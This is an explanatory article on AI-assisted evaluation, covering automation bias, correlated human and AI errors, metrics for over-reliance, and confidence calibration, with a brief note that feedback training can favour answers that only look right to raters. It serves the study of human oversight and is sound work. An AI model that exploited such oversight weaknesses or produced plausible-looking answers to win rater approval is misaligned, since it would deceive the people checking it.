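# Decision-support designs that preserve human independence in AI-assisted evaluation

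## AI-assisted evaluation and the loss of independent judgment

In AI-assisted evaluation, a person judges a case with help from an artificial intelligence (AI) system and remains responsible for the result. The case may be a text that another AI system wrote, a medical scan, a court file or a paper under peer review. The person is the reviewer (also called a rater, reader, judge or referee, depending on the field), and the AI's stated answer is its verdict. Psychologists who study automation, radiologists and, more recently, AI safety researchers have all found that reviewers tend to follow the verdict even when it is wrong. Various designs try to prevent this, mostly by changing which parts of the AI's work the reviewer sees, and when.

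Fact-checking gives a simple example. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to check single sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. In a representative item, a user has asked why some lakes are green, and the rater must decide whether one sentence of the reply, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", is accurate. In the assisted versions of the task, a blue box above the sentence shows the output of an AI fact-checker that has already searched the web.

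*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI, in which software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious regions. Scans with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one, who looked first without the marks and then with them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such trials, reports that screening with the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and required 44% less reading work.

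### Why AI developers need it

Developers use human ratings both to train models and to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer. For DeepMind's fact-checker, raters wrote the demonstrations it learned from, and their preferences trained the scoring model that picks which output to display. A separate pool of trained raters supplied the reference answers for the test. If raters prefer answers that only look right, training makes the model produce more of them.

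Even a single sentence is hard to check. On 1,918 sentences from late 2023 and early 2024, Jain and colleagues found that an unaided rater agreed with the reference answer 75.1% of the time, a majority vote of several raters 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker working alone 87.7%. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting problem as a dependency trap, in which people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but need human judgment in those same areas to know whether the AI still works. Giving raters an AI assistant is the obvious remedy, but it adds a machine's opinion to a check that was supposed to be human.

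### Two senses of independence

Reviewer independence is the degree to which a reviewer's judgment rests on the case itself rather than simply following the AI's verdict. Suppose the AI's verdict on a sentence switched from "accurate" to "inaccurate" while the sentence and all the sources stayed the same. An independent reviewer would give the same answer either way. A reviewer who changes her mind because the AI found a government nutrition table has lost no independence in this sense, since the table would have changed her mind under either verdict.

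In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), five crowd workers labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The overlap between the crowd's labels and GPT-4's rose sharply in every condition where workers saw GPT-4's suggestions. Because the task was subjective, the shift does not prove that the workers made errors, and some may have recognised a fitting label they would otherwise have overlooked. But a developer who graded GPT-4 against these assisted labels would be grading it partly against its own suggestions.

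Independence can also be statistical, meaning that the reviewer is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. Reviewer and AI errors can be related even when neither influences the other. DeepMind's unaided raters never saw the AI's output, but on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, they were right 71.3% of the time when the AI was right and only 61.5% when it was wrong. These figures imply that rater and AI were both wrong on about 15% of ratings, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The errors overlap because some sentences are harder for both people and software.

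Statistical independence matters because it determines how much a second check adds. Suppose a human misses 20% of faults and an AI misses 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same fault in 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% of cases. If the reviewer always copies the AI, the pair misses 10%, and if the reviewer copies it in a random half of cases, the pair misses 6%. This loss is hard to notice because the reviewer's own miss rate falls as copying increases, from 20% with no copying to 15% and then 10%. Anyone who scored only the reviewer would conclude that the AI was helping and would not see that the second check was catching fewer of the AI's misses.

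In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) applies the same multiplication to laboratory safety. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI spots 70%, together they would miss 6%. If the researcher is tired and spots only half, they would miss 15%. These figures are projections, not measurements, and they assume that the two make errors independently and that the researcher acts on the AI's warnings. Radpour identifies uncritical deference to wrong outputs as the most dangerous condition because it correlates the person's errors with the AI's, but expects errors to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises, which seems optimistic.

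*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how often clinicians and models err on the same cases, rather than assume their errors are independent. In its hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician errs in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases. The rate in the example is 2.1 times that. Knight and Leveson (1986) found a similar problem in real software when they ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. A clinician's answer can also influence the model's. A later analysis of 58 sampled cases from a trial by Everett and colleagues, cited by Amoei and colleagues, found that the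 model repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, against 3% when it answered first.

Replacing the human with a second AI system may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the agreement expected from higher accuracy alone. Amoei and colleagues report a comparison by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 case descriptions, in which physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other. A human check that stays independent can therefore improve an evaluation even when the human is the weaker judge.

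Reviewers can also go wrong while weighing the AI's opinion conscientiously. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats her own reading and the AI's as two separate witnesses when they draw partly on the same evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the precisions of her prior knowledge, her own reading and the AI's (precision is the inverse of the error's variance), and let T be their sum. Her expected loss is

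1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

where λ measures the overlap. With all three precisions set to 1, the loss is 1/3 when nothing overlaps and 5/9 when the overlap is complete (λ = 1). Without the AI it would be 1/2. She has counted the shared evidence twice, and the second opinion has left her worse off than none.

### Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. Human-factors researchers first described it in aviation. In a review, it typically leads the reviewer to skip a check. Conti and colleagues give the example of a radiologist in a busy screening session who sees that the software has marked nothing, signs the report as negative without looking closely, and misses a small mass that the software also missed.

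Attitudes towards AI appear to matter. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which people corrected AI-suggested labels, found that those less favourable to AI were more accurate because they left fewer wrong labels in place, although more than half of the participants had skipped the attitude survey. Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with false AI categories and found that experience gave partial protection at best. It is also unclear how much of the bias is specific to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount.

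Anchoring is the tendency of an early figure, whatever its origin, to pull later estimates toward it. Conti and colleagues imagine a radiologist who has noticed faint spiculations (fine lines radiating from a mass) on a scan that the software gives a low malignancy score. The radiologist starts from the low score, adjusts too little for the lines, and reports the lesion as probably benign, but it turns out to be an invasive cancer. Unlike the radiologist who signed without looking, this one examined the scan, but the early score influenced how they interpreted the lines.

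Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, and it affects how people search for evidence. A rater who has read "accurate" at the top of the screen may type a query likely to return supporting pages and stop at the first of them. In one of the two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias would produce this result, though misleading web pages could too.

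In practice, the three biases occur together. A verdict of "accurate, 95%" comes from a machine, supplies a number and creates a belief before the rater has opened any sources.

### The single-recommendation design and its alternatives

The usual interface presents one verdict with a supporting explanation, often with the AI's confidence, meaning its stated or computed probability of being right. In DeepMind's fullest version, a sample check divides a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C into two claims, summarises the evidence on each, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence ("Accurate"), with "high (95%)" confidence. It then quotes three websites and lists the searches. The interface also includes several warnings to the rater that the material could mislead.

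This single-recommendation design is the baseline for the others, and reviewers using it can fail in two ways. Over-reliance means doing worse with the AI than without it on cases where the AI is wrong. Under-reliance means answering wrongly when the AI is right. Measuring over-reliance requires knowing how reviewers perform without the AI, whereas every wrong answer on a case the AI had right counts as under-reliance, even if the reviewer would have given the same answer unaided. A reviewer who ignores the AI completely cannot over-rely on it but also gains nothing from it.

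Jain and colleagues tested the full display on the 280 low-confidence sentences, where the AI was right only 60.5% of the time. When the AI was right, assisted raters were right 84% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, assisted raters' odds of being right were roughly half those of unaided raters. The gains and losses cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In a version without the confidence figure, a bonus for accurate work did not remove the over-reliance. In a later round with more practised raters, the full display lowered overall accuracy. The low-confidence sentences are an unfavourable sample for any display that shows a verdict first, because the AI is often wrong on them. Across a whole workload in which the AI is nearly always right, a weak rater would score higher by simply copying it, but human checks exist largely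 to catch the cases it gets wrong.

Each alternative changes something in this display. Some keep the verdict but express uncertainty about it with a percentage or a hedged phrase. Prediction sets replace the single answer with a list of possible answers, built to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Flags and category labels show only which side of a cut-off a score falls on, and a confidence cut-off can determine which cases reach a human at all. Evidence-only displays keep the search results and quotations but omit the conclusion. With two-sided arguments, the reviewer reads an AI-written case for each option, while in debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. Timing rules can leave the AI's output unchanged but require the reviewer to commit to a judgment before seeing it, alone or as a member of a panel.

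### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such a system must be provided to users in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and to disregard, override or reverse that output. The article comes closer to requiring independence for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Union or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

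Awareness is a modest requirement. DeepMind's raters over-relied on the full display despite its warnings. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, cited by Amoei and colleagues, physicians with 20 hours of training in AI literacy were still 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate when a language model gave them wrong recommendations. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it plainly was not enough. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems neglects design and context as causes of the bias.

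The duty does not yet apply. Under an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The original date for the Annex III uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The same article lists medical devices among the regulated products, so high-risk software that reads scans as a medical device has until August 2028. Systems already on the market before the applicable date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

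## Measuring independence and error detection

The average accuracy of reviewers who work with an AI combines two very different figures. Let p be the share of cases on which the AI's verdict is right, R the reviewers' accuracy on those cases, and W their accuracy on error trials, the cases on which the verdict is wrong. The average is then

pR + (1 − p)W

When an AI is right 90% of the time, reviewers' accuracy on the cases it gets right (R) counts nine times as much toward their overall accuracy as their accuracy on the cases it gets wrong (W). If W fell from 75% to 37.5%, reviewers would catch half as many of the AI's errors, yet a rise of just over four points in R would keep overall accuracy from falling. Any test of a design therefore has to report R and W separately.

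W measures the reviewers' error detection, and it means little without an unassisted baseline. On the low-confidence sentences that the AI got wrong in the study by Jain and colleagues, where unaided raters scored 61.5%, a W of 60% would be almost no loss, but it would be a serious one on cases that people normally find easy. The figure to report is

change in error detection = W with the AI − W without it

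and a clearly negative value is over-reliance. Many experiments use a looser definition. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. Thirteen of them reported over-reliance as the acceptance of wrong advice, while only about five measured what advice did to accuracy compared with no advice. Under the looser definition, a reviewer who would have made the same mistake alone counts as over-relying.

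### The break-even rule

Suppose a design raises accuracy by g when the AI is right and lowers it by l when the AI is wrong. Average accuracy changes by

pg − (1 − p)l

which is positive only if

p > l/(g + l)

The right-hand side is the AI's break-even accuracy. If a design lowers performance on trials where the AI is wrong by twice as much as it raises performance on the other trials, it gives a net benefit only when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

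In this invented example, reviewers working alone are right on 75% of cases, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Their accuracy changes as follows with design A, a persuasive display, and design B, a more reserved one.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Average if the AI is 90% accurate | Average if the AI is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 75% | 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Design A | 92% | 45% | 87.3% | 73.2% |
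| Design B | 80% | 76% | 79.6% | 78.4% |

Design A gains 17 points when the AI is right and loses 30 when it is wrong, so it breaks even when the AI is right 64% of the time (30/47). Design B gains slightly in both cases, so it has no break-even point. A does 12 points better than B when the AI is right and 31 points worse when it is wrong, so A has the higher average only if the AI is right more than 72% of the time. With a 90% accurate AI, A's average is almost eight points higher than B's, even though A cuts error detection from 75% to 45%.

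Design A is the right choice if all mistakes are equally serious, the AI's accuracy is reliably above 72%, and a person has to make the decision anyway. The last condition matters because the AI alone would score 90%, more than either design, so anyone who cared only about average accuracy and was free to remove the reviewer would do so.

Design B is the right choice if the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, as when a developer uses human ratings to test a model. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 100 wrong. Reviewers using A catch 45 of these errors and reviewers using B catch 76, but reviewers using A get 108 more of the other 900 cases right. B is better once missing an AI error is more than about 3.5 times as bad as any other mistake (108/31). In screening for a dangerous disease, the ratio could easily be higher.

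B also creates more work. If each case has only two possible answers, B's reviewers reject 256 verdicts, of which 180 were right, while A's reject 117, of which 72 were right. Someone has to settle those disputes, and B is worthwhile only if that person can tell which of the rejected verdicts were wrong.

### Measures of changed minds

Comparing assisted with unassisted groups shows how much advice changes accuracy, but not which reviewers changed their minds. To find that out, experimenters use the judge-advisor system, a procedure from the psychology of advice in which a person answers, sees the advice and then answers again. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of it.

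The simplest measure is the switching rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as

switching rate = cases where the reviewer switched to the AI's answer / cases where her first answer differed from the AI's

For numerical judgments, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A radiologist first puts the chance of cancer at 20%, then revises it to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60%. She has moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's estimate, so she gave its advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. The weight is undefined when her first estimate equals the AI's.

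Neither formula takes the correct answer into account. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if the two estimates are equally precise and their errors are unrelated, but far too high if the AI is guessing. Experimenters can calculate both measures separately for trials where the AI was wrong, which at least shows how far its advice moved people.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built correctness into the measure. They use two ratios:

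relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the reviewer switched to the AI's right answer / cases where she was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the reviewer kept her right answer / cases where she was first right and the AI was wrong

A perfect reviewer scores 1 on both RAIR and RSR. A reviewer who always adopts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never changes her mind has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

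Schemmer and colleagues measured the ratios in a study of 200 online participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the software gave only its verdict, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. When it also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant change (p = 0.05), and RSR fell to 69.5%, which was not a statistically significant change.

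A reviewer with a high RSR can still miss many of the AI's errors. The ratio counts only the errors on which her initial answer was right, so with two possible answers, her error detection rate is roughly her initial accuracy on error trials multiplied by RSR. If she is initially right on 55% of those trials and has an RSR of 72%, she catches only about 40% of the AI's errors. RSR leaves out every case where she and the AI made the same mistake from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whom the reviewer relied on. That is reasonable for a study of advice, but these cases matter for oversight because the errors get past both the AI and the reviewer.

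### Sensitivity and bias

A reviewer can catch more of the AI's errors simply by distrusting it more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from work on radar, separates this from a real improvement in judgment. Let H be the rate at which a reviewer rejects wrong verdicts and F the rate at which she rejects right ones. The theory converts each rate into a position z on the standard normal curve and defines

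sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is zero if she rejects right and wrong verdicts equally often, and grows as she gets better at telling them apart. A positive c means she leans towards accepting verdicts, and a negative c means she leans towards rejecting them. These formulas assume that her impressions of right and wrong verdicts follow normal curves of equal width.

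If the invented example has two possible answers per case, an unassisted reviewer's answer conflicts with 75% of the wrong verdicts and 25% of the right ones, so d′ is 1.35 and c is 0. Design A gives a d′ of 1.28 and a c of 0.77. Its reviewers tell right verdicts from wrong ones no better than unassisted reviewers do. They accept more verdicts of both kinds, and their average rises because most verdicts are right. Design B gives a d′ of 1.55 and a c of 0.07, so its reviewers discriminate modestly better, even though Design A has the higher average.

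The same check changes the interpretation of the hotel-review experiment. The 72% RSR means that 28% of people abandoned a right answer when the advice was wrong, while 30% abandoned a wrong answer when the advice was right. Because they switched at almost the same rate whether it helped or hurt, the RSR looks more like a general reluctance to switch than the ability to recognise wrong advice that Schemmer and colleagues took it to show. With the highlighted words, the two rates were 31% and 39%, so participants discriminated slightly between right and wrong advice. Adding RAIR and RSR is a quick test for any such experiment. A reviewer who switches at random gets a total of 1, and the totals here were 1.01 without the highlighted words and 1.08 with them.

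More recent experiments with written explanations have produced both patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four points. However, they increased agreement with the AI by a similar amount whether it was right or wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. They agreed with right answers 62.5% of the time when shown only the verdict and 89.2% when a language model also explained it. Explanations also increased how often they found the right answer on trials where the AI was wrong, from 27.5% to 47.5%, and a change in bias alone cannot raise both figures.

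When a task has more than two options, a person can rightly reject the AI's verdict and still pick a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues count a recovery only if the participant picks the right answer. Rejection may be enough for a reviewer who only flags errors, but a reviewer who supplies the final label needs to find the right answer.

Reviewers' self-reports cannot replace any of these measures. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants solved visual puzzles in three steps. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and stayed level, at 48.8%, when they saw its explanation. Their confidence changed only when they saw the explanation.

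### Reasonable decisions that turn out wrong

All the measures so far judge a decision by its outcome. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this can misdiagnose the problem. In several experiments where a human-AI team did better than the human but worse than the AI, most of the lost accuracy came from people accepting wrong AI verdicts, which the usual definition calls over-reliance. The team's accuracy alone would suggest that people should have followed the AI more.

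Their alternative compares the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses between her own first answer and the AI's. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 two-option cases, and the AI is right on 54 of the 60 familiar cases and 16 of the 40 unusual ones. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the ideal reviewer follows the AI on the familiar cases and keeps her own answer on the unusual ones, for 54 + 24 = 78 right answers. She still accepts six wrong AI answers and rejects sixteen right ones, which an outcome-based measure would count as over-reliance and under-reliance, respectively.

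Guo and colleagues then divide any shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. They express both as a share of the most that combining the two judgments could add. Here that is eight correct answers, the difference between 78 and the 70 that a reviewer would get by always following the AI. A reviewer who does always follow it has a reliance loss of 8/8 = 1 and no discrimination loss. One who follows it on 60 cases chosen at random relies on it as often as she should, but gets only 54 answers right. That is 24 fewer than 78, so her discrimination loss is 24/8 = 3. Telling her how accurate the AI is would not help, because she already trusts it to the right degree.

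The calculation requires the reviewer's first answer and a model of what an ideal observer could infer from each case. Experimenters rarely have such a model outside simple tasks. Guo and colleagues also define over-reliance as following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, so a reviewer can over-rely without doing worse on error trials than she would alone.

### Meta-analyses of human-AI teams

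In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) made the largest early attempt to combine such experiments. They followed a preregistered plan to search three sets of databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each paper had to report the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 74 papers they kept, out of 5,126, contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They expressed results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

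On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than humans or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not show complementarity. The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27). Tasks in which people created something showed a gain of 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. Recchia and colleagues note that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

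A larger difference depended on whether the human or the AI performed better alone. The team outperformed both when the human was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People who scored 81% alone at classifying birds reached 90% with the AI, while people who scored 55% alone at spotting fake hotel reviews reached only 69%, below the AI's score.

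Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. A simpler explanation may be that people usually had the final say in these experiments. If they are better than the AI, they already perform at the level the team has to beat, so any useful advice takes them above it. But they have to defer to a stronger AI on almost every case just to match it.

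Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. This is limited evidence against those displays because the effect sizes compare overall performance. A display that improved performance when the AI was right and reduced it equally when the AI was wrong would also show no average effect. The experiments also varied greatly, and the factors examined explained only part of the variation.

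Most of these experiments used older AI systems, but the pattern has persisted with newer ones. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a later meta-analysis by the same group, found that teams outperformed humans alone by g = 0.53 across 1,955 effect sizes. In the 171 effect sizes that also included the AI working alone, teams again did worse than the better of the human or the AI, by 0.35. That only 171 effect sizes included the AI alone shows how seldom experimenters report the comparison needed to tell whether the person adds anything.

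### Limits of laboratory evidence

Experimenters use planted or hand-picked errors because natural ones are scarce. An AI that is right 98% of the time produces only 20 error trials per 1,000 cases. The hotel-review model was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose equal numbers of its right and wrong verdicts. Recchia and colleagues point out that in many studies of AI oversight, the AI argues for the wrong side half the time. An even split gives experimenters equal statistical power on trials where the AI is right and trials where it is wrong, but it also makes deferring to the AI a poor strategy, which it would not be with a real system that is usually right.

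The share of correct advice in an experiment can determine its headline result. Suppose that the hotel-review participants who saw only the AI's verdict were equally accurate at first, at 55.5%, whether the AI was right or wrong. Their two ratios then imply that they ended at about 69% when it was right and 40% when it was wrong, so the AI had to be right about 54% of the time for them to break even. In the experiment it was right half the time, which made a loss almost certain, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points. At the model's true accuracy of 86%, the same behaviour would have produced a gain of about nine points.

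Reweighting the results in this way corrects the average, but it assumes that people would treat the AI the same if it were wrong on 2% of cases rather than 50%. They would probably check it less carefully. If so, laboratory figures overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in ordinary work, where errors are rare and reviewers have stopped expecting them.

Even when researchers plant errors, the samples are often small. In one of the puzzle experiments by Cohen and colleagues, each condition had 20 people with four error trials each, or 80 responses. Recovery rates ranged from 16.2% to 37.5% across displays, but the difference fell short of significance (p = 0.055). An experiment can easily have enough data to detect a gain in average accuracy but too little to reveal an accompanying drop in error detection.

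Participants also rarely find out whether they were right. In the hotel-review experiment, they received feedback on two practice items and none after that. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers in the Vaccaro meta-analysis and found tentative evidence that human–AI teams did better when participants received feedback. Explanations were associated with better team results when there was feedback and worse results when there was none. Most of these experiments did not vary feedback, so the studies that gave it may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, a radiologist who later sees biopsy results may learn when to doubt the software, whereas a rater of chatbot answers may never get such feedback.

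People improve with practice, so assisted and unaided raters need to be compared at the same stage of a study. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences rose by 7.6 points, to 82.7%, in a later round. Comparing the later assisted raters with the earlier unaided baseline would have overstated the AI's benefit by including gains that came from experience.

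Most of the evidence comes from people without relevant expertise. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used lay people or crowd workers and seven simulated the AI. It is unclear how the reliance on non-experts biases the results, because experts have more knowledge with which to challenge a wrong verdict but also more cases to get through. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference by type of participant.

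Reviewers' existing knowledge can also make an oversight method look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who consulted a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, those who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy produces complementarity without anyone judging the model's arguments, and its advantage shrinks as models learn what the reviewers know.

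Mistakes in the reference answers distort results most on the trials where the AI is counted as wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 two-option cases, and the reference answers are wrong on a random 5%. The experimenter will count 140 AI errors, of which 45 are cases the AI had right. If the AI is 98% accurate, 49 of the 68 apparent errors are cases it had right. Reviewers who correctly agree with the AI on those cases will look over-reliant. The reference answers therefore need to be more accurate as the AI improves. Results also depend on scoring conventions. DeepMind's study counted ratings of "disputed" and "unsupported" as "inaccurate", which is defensible but not the only choice.

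An AI can also present sound evidence but reach the wrong verdict. It might find the correct nutrition table, misread it and call a true sentence false. The case counts as an error trial, yet a reviewer who reads the table is better off than one who never saw it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of over-reliance has this weakness, since it sorts cases by the final verdict rather than the quality of each step. Conversely, an AI can reach the right verdict with a bad explanation, and a reviewer who accepts it scores as correct without having checked anything.

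In medicine, the measured outcome is often a proxy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most studies reported benefits from human-AI teams, but usually on short-term task measures rather than patient outcomes.

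## Confidence scores and hedged wording

A confidence score shown alongside the AI's verdict gives the reviewer a reason to doubt some verdicts more than others. This can improve error detection only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and the reviewer has some knowledge of her own to check the verdict against. Most of the disappointing results come from experiments where one of these conditions failed.

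### Where the number comes from

The way to get a confidence score from a language model that takes the least computation is to use the probabilities the model calculates while writing. A model produces text in small units called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If the verdict is a single token, such as "faulty", its probability can serve as the confidence score. Some developers do not release these probabilities, but users can instead ask the model the same question many times and count how often its answers agree, after grouping answers that differ only in wording. This takes many times as much computation. A third option is to ask the model how likely it is to be right.

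Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared token probabilities with stated confidence in a puzzle task. A person described a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1 had to find it among 24 similar ones. The model chose correctly 53% of the time, but its token probabilities averaged 97%. When asked in a separate prompt to divide its confidence among all the pieces, it gave its chosen piece 55% on average, close to its accuracy.

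The model's stated uncertainty still failed to reflect a common kind of error. It rose along with errors when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer, but barely changed when they instead added look-alike pieces, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The model often moved most of its belief to a single look-alike instead of dividing it between the candidates, so its confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

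### Checking calibration

To check calibration, a developer sorts cases with known answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right verdicts. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

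Suppose an AI reports 90% confidence on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them, and reports 60% confidence on another 100 and is right on 60. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of cases, is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. In the puzzle task, the ECE was 0.44 for the token probabilities and 0.15 for the stated beliefs.

Developers can correct a miscalibrated score without retraining the model. Isotonic regression uses cases with known answers to map raw scores to observed frequencies. It assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower chance of being right. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. In Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error of a rain-forecasting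 model from 0.089 to 0.008 and left its accuracy at about 80%.

A well-calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. An AI that is right on 75% of cases and reports 75% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot help anyone tell a right verdict from a wrong one. A score's ability to separate right verdicts from wrong ones is called discrimination. It is often measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of GPT-4.1's token probabilities from 0.44 to 0.16, but their AUROC barely changed, going from 0.64 to 0.62. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), reflects both calibration and discrimination.

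Both properties also depend on the mix of cases. The stated beliefs in the puzzle task had an AUROC of 0.65 overall, but only 0.50 on the harder choices that Poelitz and colleagues later showed to people, where the model was right only 36% of the time. A developer who tests a score on a whole workload could therefore miss that it is no better than chance on the cases that most need review.

### Percentages, bands and phrases

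An interface can show confidence as a percentage, a phrase, or a band such as low, medium or high. It can also show a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on similar cases", which many people find easier to interpret. A band is quicker to read but hides differences within it, since 71% and 89% might both appear as "medium". DeepMind's fact-checker combined a band with a percentage.

Phrases are less predictable. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different expressions. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% after a version that mentioned "some uncertainty" and offered a guess, and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". Reliance also varied widely between phrases that a developer might well treat as synonyms. It was 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after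 "I'm quite sure it's". "I would answer it's" expresses no particular degree of confidence but also produced 68%, so a model that leaves out a hedge can sound fairly sure.

Models often leave out expressions of uncertainty. In the puzzle task, three OpenAI models used a general hedge on fewer than 1% of turns. When working from images, they asked for clarification on 3.5% (GPT-4.1) to 16.7% (GPT-5) of turns. Training on human feedback may contribute to this, because it can penalise models for expressing uncertainty.

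### Combining the score with an independent check

Ideally, a reviewer would treat the AI's confidence as a starting point and adjust it by the strength of her own evidence. The calculation is easiest in odds. Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance that an answer is faulty, which is odds of 7:3. The reviewer then makes her own check, and what she finds is four times likelier if the answer is sound than if it is faulty. She multiplies the two:

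7:3 × 1:4 = 7:12

The chance that the answer is faulty is now 7/19, or about 37%. She should still reject it if approving a faulty answer is more than 12/7 (about 1.7) times as bad as rejecting a sound one.

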